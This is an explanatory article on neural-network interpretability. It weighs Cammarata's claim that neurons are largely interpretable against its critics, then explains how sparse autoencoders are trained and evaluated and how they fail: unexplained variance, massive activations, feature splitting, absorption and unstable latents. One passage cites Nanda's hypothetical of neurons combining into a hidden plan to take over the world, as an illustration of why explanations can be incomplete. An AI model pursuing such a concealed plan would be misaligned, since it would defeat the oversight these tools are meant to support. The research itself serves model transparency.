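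Cammarata began with the old picture of the cat-and-car neuron, asked what one thing it might be detecting, and proposed a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases are stronger evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars are, since the label "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. Cat legs, which were in the 2020 description, fit the V shape less obviously. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

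Cammarata withdraws a second piece of evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. They took this for superposition, with the car stored in a combination of neurons that later neurons would read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

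Instead of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops in training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When decoded, the addresses turned out to contain "pr" words too.

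The two theories make different predictions about small networks. In the toy model, a network with too few dimensions for its sparse features stores unrelated ones together. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated things. He blames the original's messy last layer on its architecture. With later improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, he judges 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable, where he had once found almost none. This is better evidence than the V shape because it doesn't depend on one neuron, but it comes from an image classifier, and Cammarata himself judged what was interpretable.

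### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are not like for like

The essay's headline estimate for language models is that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata compares this with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that counted as interpretable in his project at OpenAI in 2023, by its most generous measure. Many readers took the two figures as a measure of progress.

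A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in Qwen3-32B have two poles because each neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the incoming vector. One number, the gate, first passes through a smooth function that resembles a ReLU, while the other can have either sign. If the gate is 3, the function gives 2.86, so the activation is +5.7 when the other number is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, the function gives −0.14, and the activation stays close to zero unless the other number has a large magnitude.

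A neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream. A large negative activation therefore adds a multiple of −w, which can have a different effect from adding w. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model whose neurons have no gate and whose activations never fall below about −0.17, so only their positive activations can be large.

Counting poles makes the share with one main job look higher than counting neurons would. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, then between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have one at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole also counts as two successes, although most people would call it polysemantic.

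The criterion changed as well. In 2023 a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the neuron counted towards the 1.7 per cent if the description predicted its activations well enough. A neuron could fail because it had no simple meaning or because the description was bad. The new estimate comes from judging whether a pole has one main function, using much better tools. thezvi, who thinks well of the work overall, says the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

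A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and took a random sample of 500. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks that about 70 per cent of them have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise from 1.7 per cent, and a cleaner model can't explain it because the model is the same. The remaining explanations are the better tools and the looser criterion, but we can't tell from the sample how much each contributed.

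Whether a neuron has one main job depends partly on which activations count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so it has one job if only strong activations count and a cluster of related jobs if weak ones count too. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage of neurons with one main job changes with this threshold, and with what a person is willing to call one thing. In the sets he has examined more closely, which he calls relatively small samples, he estimates that nearer 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count. That is a weaker claim than saying they each have one main job.

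### The dispute over a single meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he complained that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

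In the essay, why meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. Cammarata, in the passages that thezvi quotes, counts a neuron with several meanings as a single unit and argues that the meanings share it because the network handles them alike. This changes the claim from "neurons have one meaning" to "neurons don't have arbitrary meanings", which is easier to defend but less useful for explaining an output. If the pole for "do it yourself" is active, someone explaining the output still has to find out which of its meanings applied.

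Searching for what a neuron's examples have in common is also risky, because a clever enough describer can find similarities in almost any set of examples. A good control would be to shuffle examples from different neurons and see how often the same describer finds "one main job" in the shuffled sets. A label is also more credible if it predicts new cases, as the V shape seems to.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues including Cammarata, is the companion paper promised in the essay. It appeared on 10 November 2026 and puts more weight on prediction. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. The results therefore don't test the 90 per cent estimate, which was for Qwen3-32B.

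In one study, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The 95 per cent figure overstates how good the descriptions are, because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron's subject, so even a vague description would often be enough to tell them apart.

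A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100 per cent is the most such a repair could achieve. Most neurons had only one role or one that mattered far more than the others, but Tigges and colleagues say some are "genuinely polysemantic". They also define roles by how a neuron interacts with the rest of the network and treat similarity of meaning as a secondary question, so their count of roles doesn't settle Nanda's complaint.

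In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approached the question by studying neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, which an automated description of its inputs missed entirely. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. This independently supports part of Cammarata's view, though a neuron could pass this test and still do unrelated things at its two poles.

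*Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two other critics who doubt that readable neurons would amount to understanding a model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because labelling a neuron is closer to defining a word, and a person can know what every word in a contract means without knowing what the contract commits them to.

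Nanda also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, which explains why the step from neurons to models is so hard. His example, in Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when combined with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 1.3 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand would come to between 65,000 and 130,000.

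Cammarata, by contrast, expects the work to get easier as the map fills in, because explanations constrain each other like answers in a crossword. But a crossword solver knows that every square has an answer and that somebody has checked the grid, and a researcher mapping a network has no such assurance. Cammarata also raises the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs, which he labels highly speculative. Potts's word "hunch" seems fair for this part of the essay but too harsh for the part on retrained image models.

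### What neuron labels cover

Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation would need to include a great many neurons. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero on each token and found that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. But in Qwen3-32B, the remaining 7.8 per cent would still be 128,000 neurons for a single token.

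The true figure for that model may well be higher. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) used the same 2.9 per cent limit to measure the share of neurons that 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of one output can't list all of these neurons, so it has to select some or group them, and grouping them raises the question of the right units again.

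Unlike any learned dictionary, neurons account for all of the MLP's contribution to the residual stream, because that contribution is exactly the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector. But the stream also contains the starting vector and everything the attention layers have added, and neuron labels don't describe either.

Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, the residual stream would still have superposition. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, whose output vectors can't all be perpendicular because the stream has only 5,120 dimensions. Unless most of the neurons duplicate one another's meanings, the stream has to carry more meanings than it has dimensions. Evidence for neurons like Cammarata's is therefore also evidence for overlapping directions in the stream.

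Anyone who recorded the neuron activations can look up which neurons fired, but someone who has only the residual vector has to work back from a sum to its parts, as in the three-feature example. Claims about where a model "was" in latent space are usually about that vector, so they need directions. Neurons could supply some of these directions. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, which suggests that a labelled neuron's output vector can serve as a labelled direction well beyond its own layer.

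## Building a dictionary of features and measuring what it misses

Researchers most often find candidate feature directions in recorded activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction in latent space and a strength that depends on the activation vector. Researchers can label the latents that are active for a vector and use them to explain an output. These latents almost never account for the whole vector, so an explanation based on them needs a measure of what the dictionary missed.

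### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder computes the strength of each latent from the activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a fixed offset c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and eᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and offset for latent i. Training sets all these values and leaves the language model unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, minimised the average, over activations from a large sample of text, of

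‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The squared length ‖x − x̂‖² measures the reconstruction error. The remaining term penalizes the total strength of the active latents, weighted by λ. Each strength is multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of its direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

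The penalty is essential because a dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly by just restating its coordinates. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, 10,240 latents would be enough, with one for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half. Suppose that many activations lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a plane. To rebuild the vector (3, 4), the axis latents need strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7, whereas a single latent along (0.6, 0.8) needs a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single latent has the lower total strength, so the penalty favours the direction that the data follow.

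The penalty also makes the SAE's strengths too low, even when it has found the right direction. If a latent's correct strength is 5 and λ is 0.4, the loss (5 − f)² + 0.4f is lowest at f = 4.8. Newer designs avoid this by restricting which latents can be active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any strength above it unchanged. With strengths of 5, 2, 0.6 and 0.1, a TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps 5 and 2, while a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 0.5 keeps 0.6 as well. The length of a TopK list therefore depends mostly on the researcher's choice of k and doesn't show how many features the model was using.

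### Layer, size and scale

SAE training reached its largest scale in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. All three covered the residual stream at the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute.

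On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and each dictionary explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but its roughly 11.7 million live latents were only about 11 times as many. The team expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

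A dictionary for the middle layer can't describe a state at any other layer, and covering every layer takes a very large number of weights. For Qwen3-32B, an SAE with about a million latents would need 5,120 encoder weights and 5,120 decoder weights for each latent, or about 10.7 billion in all. Sixty-four of these SAEs, one per layer, would have about 21 times as many weights as Qwen3-32B itself.

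Open collections therefore tend to use many smaller dictionaries. Google's Gemma Scope includes SAEs with 65,536 latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, about 1.7 million latents in total. According to Shi and colleagues, training the full Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Google released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, and Qwen-Scope provided open dictionaries for the Qwen models in 2026.

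### Labelling latents by their strongest examples

An SAE numbers its latents but doesn't label them, so researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 for each latent they discussed. For latent 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, these were mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of a latent's activations fitted its label. Strong activations nearly always fitted, but weaker ones were less specific. The bridge latent, for example, also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A label based on the top 20 examples is therefore less reliable when the latent is only weakly active in the state someone wants to explain.

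Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) ran 1.7 million sentences through the small open model SmolLM2 and collected the 16 strongest examples for each of 36,864 latents at one layer. They put double angle brackets around the token that activated the latent and asked GPT5-mini to describe briefly what the examples had in common.

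Some of the resulting labels describe the brackets. One describes a latent that responds to interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", but the markup almost certainly came from the prompt, not from SmolLM2's text. Such a label can look convincing beside its examples because they all contain the brackets. Testing the label on new text without brackets would expose the mistake.

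A latent may also be inactive on some text that its label describes, and checking the label only where the latent is active won't reveal this. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity, their term for how reliably a latent activates when its label applies, harder to measure. If a "drug dosage" latent is inactive on a question about painkillers, the model may still represent dosage through another latent or in the part of the vector that the dictionary leaves out.

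### What "80 per cent explained" leaves out

The standard measure of what an SAE captures is variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, so x − x̄ is the centred activation, the part that varies between tokens. The unexplained remainder is x − x̂.

Because the formula uses squared lengths, the percentage makes the remainder look smaller than it is. If an SAE explains 80 per cent of the variance, the squared length of the remainder is 20 per cent of the squared length of the centred activation, so its length is √0.2, or about 45 per cent, of the centred activation's length. That figure is 59 per cent when the SAE explains 65 per cent of the variance, and 22 per cent when it explains 95 per cent.

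Such a remainder could contain whole features. Suppose a centred activation is the sum of 100 perpendicular features of equal length, so that each accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length. An SAE could score 80 per cent by rebuilding 80 features perfectly and missing the other 20, which could include "risk of harm". It could also score 80 per cent by rebuilding all 100 imperfectly, so we can't tell from the score whether any feature is missing.

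The score also varies widely between layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents to Gemma-2-2B. At each layer it used the SAE whose average number of active latents was closest to 100. On prompts for tasks such as addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. The remainder was therefore about 24 per cent as long as the centred activation at layer 0 and 73 per cent as long at layer 22. A researcher explaining an answer from layer 22 would have less than half of the variance to work with, and an average across all layers would hide this.

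When Li and Subramani ran the model with the SAEs in place, they added back the remainder, which is the part of the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct. The model therefore gave its original outputs, and they could switch off individual latents without also introducing reconstruction error. Adding back the remainder guarantees matching outputs however poor the dictionary is, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary is complete.

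### Massive activations

A dictionary can also score high on variance explained by reconstructing a few enormous values that have little to do with the features people want to find. In many models, the early MLPs write these values into a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Researchers call them massive activations, and attention heads in later layers attend heavily to the tokens that contain them. The unusually long first-token vectors that obscured plots of GPT-2 and LLaMa fit this description.

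Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9 per cent of a layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can then explain nearly all the variance by reconstructing that direction, even if it does a mediocre job on everything else. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. The variance outside that component was only about 0.11 per cent of the total, so missing a third of it lowered the score by less than 0.04 percentage points.

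If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the correction is simple:

unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, where w is about 0.97, a reported unexplained share of 0.4 per cent becomes about 13 per cent. Delisle and Tan found the formula accurate to within 0.2 per cent in the models they checked.

The list of active latents can also be misleading. A TopK SAE can rebuild one dominant direction from many latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. At tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents did this. A researcher who labelled them one by one would get a long list of apparent features, nearly all of them pieces of one direction. The pieces also differ between training runs.

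To fix this, Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and added it back after reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained share of the remaining variance by about a third, from 33 to roughly 22 per cent. In the other models the gain was less than 5 per cent, so most of their missing variance has some other cause. Leaving out the first token isn't always enough to fix the problem. It reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

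How much a published score needs correcting depends on how the dictionary's makers prepared the activations. In the open dictionaries that Delisle and Tan checked, the unexplained share outside the first component was typically 2.1 times the reported share for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Subramani's figures come from the original Gemma Scope, so they probably need little correction. For Qwen-Scope, the ratio was 98.8 on unfiltered text but about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8 per cent of activations. Qwen-Scope's makers had also removed extreme activations during training. Applying Qwen-Scope to every token of a prompt, including those with extreme activations, can therefore give a far too favourable score.

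### Whether a larger dictionary would close the gap

If the remainder consists of features that the dictionary had no room for, more latents should shrink it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the unexplained share at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for dictionaries of different sizes, with about 60 latents active per token. Shi and colleagues give the curve, for N latents, as

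unexplained share ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents, 22 per cent for a million and 19 per cent for a billion. On this curve, no dictionary of the same kind would get below 18.6 per cent. But that figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has trained, and Shi and colleagues point out that it isn't a proven limit for other methods.

Engels and colleagues then examined the remainder. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs rebuild early tokens more easily. They fitted a linear map on part of the data to predict the remainder from the original activation, then tested it on the rest of the data. If the remainder were a sum of features that the dictionary hadn't learned, the map should predict much of it, because each missing feature would still have its own direction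 in the activation.

The map predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the remainder's variation, depending on the SAE. In a similar test, 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the remainder's squared length was predictable. Engels and colleagues summarise these results as about half and more than 90 per cent, which hides how wide the ranges are. Shi and colleagues add that the score for the remainder averages over coordinates without weighting them by their variance. For example, if the map predicts 90 per cent of a coordinate with variance 9 and 10 per cent of a coordinate with variance 1, the score is 50 per cent, although the map predicts 82 per cent of the total variance.

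The predictable share of the error fell as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the part that the map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active latents did, so almost all of the reduction in error came from the predictable part. This fits the idea that larger dictionaries capture features that smaller ones miss but don't reduce another source of error.

It is unclear what that something else is. New SAEs trained on each part left 59 per cent of the unpredictable part and 54 per cent of the predictable part unexplained, and the latents of the SAE trained on the unpredictable part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features, but they are small. A weak encoder isn't the main cause of the unexplained variance. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with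 a search for the best combination of latents, the total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent and the unpredictable part hardly changed.

Another possibility is that activations contain something like noise, with no sparse structure. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data. Making the dictionary ten times larger reduced the error that depends on its size by about 9 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for activations from GPT-2. Larger dictionaries would therefore do little to reduce a noise-like component. Features that lie along curves could also leave some error, because an SAE can only approximate them with straight directions.

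The remainder still affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, which made its predictions worse, and then restored one part of the remainder at a time. Each part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to its size, including the part that looked least like features. They also found that small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. An output that depends on such a token will be hard to explain even with a much larger dictionary, and the average score does not show this.

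### Rare concepts

If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, an SAE's training set of eight billion tokens will contain it about eight times. A feature of the same strength that occurs once in a thousand tokens contributes a million times as much to the average reconstruction error, so using a latent for the common feature reduces that error far more than using it for the rare concept.

Even if training did produce a latent for the rare concept, researchers could discard it during the usual checks. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens, and this one would have a 99 per cent chance of not activating. It would also have fewer real examples than the 16 or 20 normally used for labelling. Yet the concept would appear about a thousand times in a trillion tokens processed by a chatbot.

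The evidence suggests that frequency determines which features a dictionary learns. As Engels and colleagues recount, Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether the SAE had learned it. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a similar pattern in a test with known answers. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. Two common types of SAE with 3,200 latents explained 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Other types found up to 43 per cent. Real features may be easier or harder to find than random directions, but the test shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while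 missing most of the features.

A dictionary can also miss information that a simple classifier can find. Shi and colleagues describe a model trained on chess moves, whose activations should encode the board position. Linear classifiers, each trained to detect one property of the board, scored 0.98 out of 1, while individual latents of the best SAEs scored 0.48 on the same properties. Someone who suspects that a particular feature affected an output should therefore train a classifier for it rather than rely on the dictionary alone to rule it out.

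### "Dark matter" has several meanings

Researchers often call whatever their dictionaries fail to explain "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. Shi and colleagues collected four published figures and found that they measure three different things:

| What the figure measures | Published result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations | at most 35 per cent unexplained (Templeton and colleagues) | Claude 3 Sonnet |
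| Variance in the activations | fitted floor of 18.6 per cent unexplained (Engels and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B |
| Influence on the output, traced along paths through the model | 39 per cent passes through error terms (Anthropic's circuit-tracing report, 2025) | an 18-layer model |
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | about a quarter of those tried, by the researchers' own judgement (Anthropic's case studies, 2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

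The influence figure depends on the number of steps in a path as well as on the quality of the dictionary, because a path counts as explained only if it avoids error terms (the remainders) at every step. In the circuit-tracing report, a new design raised the explained share of paths from 37 to 61 per cent. The share explained at each step rose only from 78 to 80 per cent, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If the steps were independent, the explained share of paths would be 0.78^3.7 = 40 per cent with the old design and 0.80^2.3 = 60 per cent with the new one, close to the reported values. Shorter paths can therefore account for almost all of the improvement.

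The share of prompts explained also depends on human judgement, since someone has to decide whether an explanation is satisfying. The 75 per cent left unexplained for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a share of prompts, while the figure of at most 35 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of squared length, so the table can't be used to compare how much dark matter the two models have.

Another measure, loss recovered, compares the model's prediction loss in three runs: with the original activation, with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, and with the activation's information removed. Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activation and 2.3 with the reconstruction. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 12, the SAE has recovered 97 per cent of the difference between 2.0 and 12. If replacing it with the average activation raises the loss to 5, the same SAE has recovered 90 per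 cent. Some published scores use zeros as the baseline and others use the average, so scores are comparable only when they use the same one.

### What to report beside a list of active features

Averages over a corpus are useful for comparing dictionaries, but someone explaining one output needs to know how well the dictionary covers that particular state. A list of active latents should come with:

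- the layer and token, the SAE's name and size, and how many latents were active, including any left off the list;
- the length of the remainder at that token as a share of the centred activation, and the usual figure for similar text;
- the share of variance along the first principal component, the score with that component removed, and whether the token carries a massive activation;
- the change in the probability of the output when the reconstruction replaces the activation;
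- how each label was made and tested, and how the latent's strength compares with its strength in the examples behind the label;
- the number and kind of tokens that the SAE trained on, and the results of any direct tests for features that the list lacks.

For the model that declined to give a painkiller dose, such a report might list 71 latents active at the last token of the question, with "drug dosage" and "refusal" among the strongest, and a remainder 52 per cent as long as the centred activation. It might also give the probability of declining as 0.90 normally and 0.40 when the reconstruction replaced the activation. These invented figures would mean that the refusal depended heavily on something outside the list, even if the two labels seemed to fit well. If the probability had stayed at 0.90, the active latents together would have been enough to keep the refusal likely, but the researcher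 would still have to find out which of the 71 mattered.

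## Checking whether the features belong to the model or to the method

A good reconstruction shows that an SAE's latents add up to roughly the right vector, but many different sets of latents could do that. Someone who explains the painkiller refusal by the latents "drug dosage" and "refusal" is also claiming that the model itself has these two features. The latents could instead be by-products of the SAE's training. Researchers know of several ways SAE training produces the wrong units, and they have developed controls to test whether the evidence for a latent would look just as good if the model had learned nothing.

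### Splitting

Splitting happens when one feature of the model becomes several latents. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "French" and "contract", and both features are fully active on a French contract. An SAE with one latent for each needs a total strength of 2 to rebuild the vector. A single "French contract" latent that points halfway between the two directions needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so a penalty on total strength favours it. A TopK limit favours it too, because it uses one active latent instead of two.

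The latents an SAE finds can depend on the size of its dictionary. Covering ten languages and ten kinds of document takes 20 latents if each language and each kind of document has its own, but 100 if each combination does. A larger dictionary has room for the combinations, so enlarging it can replace one correct "French" latent with ten narrower ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Leask and colleagues in which the latents changed with the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split features and still score well on the usual evaluations.

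If the list of active latents for a French contract contains "French contract" but not "French", a reader may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the language separately.

### Absorption

Absorption makes a latent that otherwise looks right stay inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both features are present whenever "short" appears, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent. The "starts with S" latent then stays inactive on "short" but still activates on "sand" and "silver". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, list absorption among the known faults of SAEs and credit a study by Chanin and colleagues.

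An encoder can easily produce such an exception. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Suppose the encoder weights of the "starts with S" latent are s − w. Then the latent's value is 1 on an ordinary S-word, whose vector contains s but not w, and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", whose vector contains s + w.

Absorption is one cause of the poor sensitivity described earlier. The model's vector for "short" still contains information about the word's first letter, but the SAE assigns that information to a latent with a different label. Similarly, a "drug dosage" latent could be inactive on "paracetamol" because the SAE has a separate latent for that drug.

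### Too few active latents

When researchers train an SAE, they choose its L0, the average number of latents active per token. They usually treat this choice as a trade-off between short lists of active latents and accurate reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that SAEs with a lower L0 mix features that tend to occur together.

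Suppose "drug dosage" and "risk of harm" are perpendicular features of length 1, and half of the texts about dosage also involve risk. If only one latent can be active, a latent that points along "drug dosage" misses the risk feature in half of these texts, so its average squared error is 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards "risk of harm" cuts the error to 0.19. Training therefore favours the tilted latent, which adds some "risk of harm" to the reconstruction even when the text involves no risk.

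Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE had a lower mean squared error than the correct directions did at the same L0 (2.73 compared with 4.88). Anyone choosing by reconstruction error would therefore have rejected the correct directions. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many of them correctly.

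Features that rarely occur together cause the opposite problem, in which the latent for one acquires a negative amount of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains some negative "Harry Potter".

They also propose a way to look for the correct L0 in a real model, where nobody knows the true features. Mixed latents share components, so they overlap more than correct ones do. In the artificial data, the latents' directions overlapped least on average at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 that this method selected matched the one that performed best at detecting concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. The agreement in Gemma-2-2B supports this, but better detection doesn't prove that the latents match the model's own features.

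### Training the same dictionary twice

If a latent reflects a unit of the model, it should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from different random starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, meaning the two directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. Random directions at GPT-2's width of 768 typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so 0.7 is far above chance.

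On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. So if two dictionaries differ only in their starting weights, roughly 4,000 of the 16,384 latents in one are missing from the other. Some latents were much more stable than others. 52 per cent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, while 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. More training helped, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

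The unstable share also varied widely between models and dictionaries. It was 0.5 per cent in one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and 47 per cent in one for the small model Pythia-160M. Researchers therefore need to measure stability for the dictionary they use.

The labels gave some indication of which latents were unstable. Unstable latents often had labels about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable ones more often had labels about phrases or meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. Switching off unstable latents also damaged the model's predictions much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

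A latent can reappear in every training run and still be wrong. Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK SAEs became more stable as fewer latents were active per token, with the share of unstable latents falling from 12 per cent at 80 active latents to 5 per cent at 32. But according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, having too few active latents makes latents mix features. If training favours mixing dosage with risk, the same mixed latent can appear in every run.

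### Subspaces that recur

An unstable latent may still describe something real about the model. Two SAEs can reconstruct the same points in a plane using different axes, so their latents will not match even though both SAEs recover the same plane.

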